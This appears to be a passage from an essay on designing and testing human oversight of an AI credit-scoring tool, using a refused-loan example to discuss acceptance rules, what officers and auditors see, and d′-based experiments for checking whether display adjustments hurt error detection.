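Variety also doesn't replace a standard. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when AI systems review code written by other AI systems, using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but that without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare code with code. Similarly, three officers with different displays would need to see the lender's statement to check the false credit-use figure.

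One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two different agents the same prompt and was more confident when their answers matched. That is reasonable only to the extent that the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### The refused loan

For the refused loan, a bank could combine most of these designs. It would keep one record, set a default display for each role, let officers adjust a few settings, which it would log, and train officers individually for a common test. It could reserve panels for a random sample of refusals and for unusually serious cases.

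The acceptance standard has to lead the officer to the false entry. A suitable rule would require the officer, before confirming a refusal, to check against its source each entry whose correction alone could reverse the decision. For this applicant, the rule leaves out late payments and recent inquiries but covers credit use and credit history, which add points only in combination. The officer would therefore check both and find the false credit-use figure.

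The rule can miss errors that matter only in combination. If the late payments and the inquiries were both false, correcting them would lower the score to 4, below the cutoff of 6, but neither entry would trigger a check on its own. The bank could extend the rule to pairs of entries, but this would require more checking.

| | Officer and auditor share | May differ between their roles | May differ between individuals |
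|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Source documents, inputs, model version, score, factor contributions and the effect of correcting each entry | The auditor also gets other refusals and the log of the officer's screen | Nothing |
| Presentation | Entries that the rule requires them to check, always visible | One case for the officer, and patterns across cases for the auditor | Text or chart, definitions, text size and the order of other entries |
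| Advice | The list of entries to verify | The auditor also gets suggestions on which refusals to examine | Nothing, unless a test shows a benefit |
| Acceptance standard | The rule above, and a notice that gives the legally required reasons and names any entry that could reverse the refusal | The auditor also checks whether the officer followed the rule | Nothing |

The auditor should reach her own verdict before she sees the officer's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly recommends that auditors of AI judges in medicine review random cases the judge did not flag, without knowing its verdict. After the bank's auditor records her finding, she can open the screen log to see whether an officer who missed the error had it on screen.

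### A test before any adjustment

A bank should test an adjustment before officers use it on real applicants. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to test oversight. Checklists are easy to use but may let ineffective oversight pass, while experiments measure whether overseers detect errors but need time and expertise. They suggest combining the two. A checklist may be enough for a change in text size, but a setting that hides entries, reorders them or changes the advice needs an experiment.

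1. Write down the acceptance standard, what counts as catching a fault, and the largest loss in detection the bank would tolerate.
2. Prepare sets of test cases with equal numbers of flawed and sound refusals. Each set should contain similar faults, and the sets should rotate between versions of the tool.
3. Have every officer use the standard version, her own adjusted version and a colleague's adjusted version, in random order and after practice with each.
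4. Record faults caught, sound refusals rejected and time taken. Ask separately how satisfied and how confident she was.
5. Compare error detection across the versions before looking at the satisfaction scores.

The rotation matters because faults differ greatly in difficulty. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the faults in one task and 75% in another. The pilot had not shown this difference. Without the rotation, an adjusted version could easily look better because it was tested on easier faults.

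The test also needs sound cases, since an officer can catch every fault by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI systems as overseers, found that more detailed accounts of how a recommendation came about made them reject more correct work. To separate skill from strictness, it uses a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of flawed cases rejected) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

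Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an officer rejects 60% of flawed refusals and 5% of sound ones with the standard version, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. With her own version she rejects 75% and 15%, for a d′ of about 1.7. She catches more faults because she has become stricter, but she is no better at telling flawed refusals from sound ones. The bank might still want a stricter officer, but it could get one by changing the instructions.

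Overseers can try a colleague's version of the tool to test whether any gain comes from the personal fit or from a better display that everyone should have, as in the crossed comparison for audits.

If each of 50 officers reviewed ten flawed cases with each version, the bank would have 500 judgments per version. If officers caught about 70% of the flawed cases with either version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±6 percentage points, or somewhat wider because judgments by the same officer are related. This is precise enough to rule out a large drop in the catch rate across the bank, but not to certify one officer's personal settings. The bank can therefore approve a type of adjustment, such as a choice between text and charts, and use each officer's regular qualifying test to look for serious problems.

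The bank should put fault detection ahead of officers' satisfaction. It can allow a version officers prefer if they catch as many faults with it, because making the work tolerable is worthwhile. If they catch fewer, it should refuse the version even if they like it more. The bank should report confidence separately, because confidence can rise without any gain in detection, as it did with the redesign by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A bank might allow such a display to save time, but it should not reduce second checks just because officers feel more certain.

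Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, but mention updates to the AI system and staff changes as possible occasions. An adaptive tool can change after every case, so the bank would have to stop it from adapting between tests or limit it to choosing among versions that have passed.
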